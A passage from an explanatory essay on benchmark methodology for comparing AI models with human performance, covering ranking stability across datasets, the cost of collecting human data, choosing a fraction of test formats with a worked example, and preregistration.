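The computer scientist Moritz Hardt partly defends benchmarks in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts most of the criticisms, including that benchmarks mislead people who compare humans with machines, but points out that models often rank the same on different datasets. Their accuracy figures do not carry over between datasets. In one test of rankings, researchers built a dataset of noisy web images that differed from ImageNet in almost everything but size. When they trained the main image classifiers of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

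Models can keep the same ranking when the test format changes, because a new format often makes the test harder or easier for all of them together. It may affect people quite differently. In Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles, o3 scored highest of the three models with both digits and pictures, but it outscored people only with digits. A stable ranking of models is therefore not evidence that a model's lead over people is stable.

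Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* makes a related distinction between two uses of a benchmark. A developer can use a benchmark as a compass, to see whether a change improves a model, even if the exact score means little. Someone who claims that AI has reached human level is using the benchmark as a certificate, which requires the score itself to be right.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt, who has a new book on the subject, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. He thinks even rankings have become less reliable for language models. Some models have seen more material similar to the test than others, and adding weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can change the order at the top. One remedy is to train every model on the same practice data before the test.

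### Can anyone afford this?

Collecting human data is expensive. In the invented study, 50 engineers work for one hour each and another 50 work for up to eight hours each. That is up to 450 hours of work, or about $20,000 at $45 an hour. The AI's runs would cost far less.

Researchers can save money by testing most people under the target conditions and only small groups in the other formats, but small groups give imprecise results. With ten engineers in a group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the group's average is about 14 points. A group that size is enough to detect a very large format effect, but not to tell who is ahead in the middle rows of the table.

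Sharing human data would spread the cost of testing people across many studies. Companies release new models every few months, and each model could take the same test under the same conditions as an earlier group of people. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving published results an identifier, so that the researchers who collected them get credit when others use them. But once the questions are public, later models may be trained on them. Keeping the questions private avoids this, but then someone has to run the test for everyone. Old human scores also don't measure how well people do with tools that have appeared since.

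### Which formats should a study test?

There are too many possible formats to test them all, since ten two-way choices already give 1,024 combinations. Researchers can leave out the many formats that don't occur in the target conditions. For example, a firm that never works from typed summaries doesn't need results for that format. Researchers can then test a carefully chosen fraction of the rest.

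In the example, four of the eight formats are enough to recover all three effects:

| Medium | Time | Reports | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed summary | 1 hour | Best of four | +20 |
| Original materials | 1 hour | One | 0 |
| Typed summary | 8 hours | One | −2 |
| Original materials | 8 hours | Best of four | −10 |

The two leads with one hour average +10 and the two with eight hours average −6, so the correct effect of time is −16. The same method gives −14 for the medium and −6 for attempts.

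The shortcut fails if the choices interact. In the version where changing both medium and time lowers the lead by 22 points, the last row becomes −2. Researchers using only the four formats would then estimate that counting a single report lowers the lead by 10 points, when it lowers it by 6. Testing half of the formats can show which choices to examine further, but researchers should still test the target conditions directly.

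The format choice that most affects a result may be one that no researcher thought to list. Gringras tested scaffolds and found that map-reduce lowered safety scores by an average of 7.3 points. A closer look showed that the software usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question, so the copies of the model were answering open questions in what was supposed to be a multiple-choice test. Researchers can find such changes by reading a sample of what the humans and the AI each received, but only if they think to look.

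Authors could also choose formats that favour their own system. Preregistration makes this harder. Before collecting data, the researchers publish the target conditions, the formats they will test and how they will analyse the results, so readers can see if they later leave out a format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what results would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this beforehand.

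Researchers can still change a preregistered plan if they disclose the change. Gringras found that the preregistered sycophancy questions did not measure sycophancy, added new ones in a published addendum, and kept the old ones as a control. The experiment on answer forms came after the main results, and Gringras labelled it exploratory.

Preregistration can't stop a company from trying 20 formats in private and then registering the three that favour its model. An independent group could choose the formats instead, but it would need access to the model and enough money to test people.
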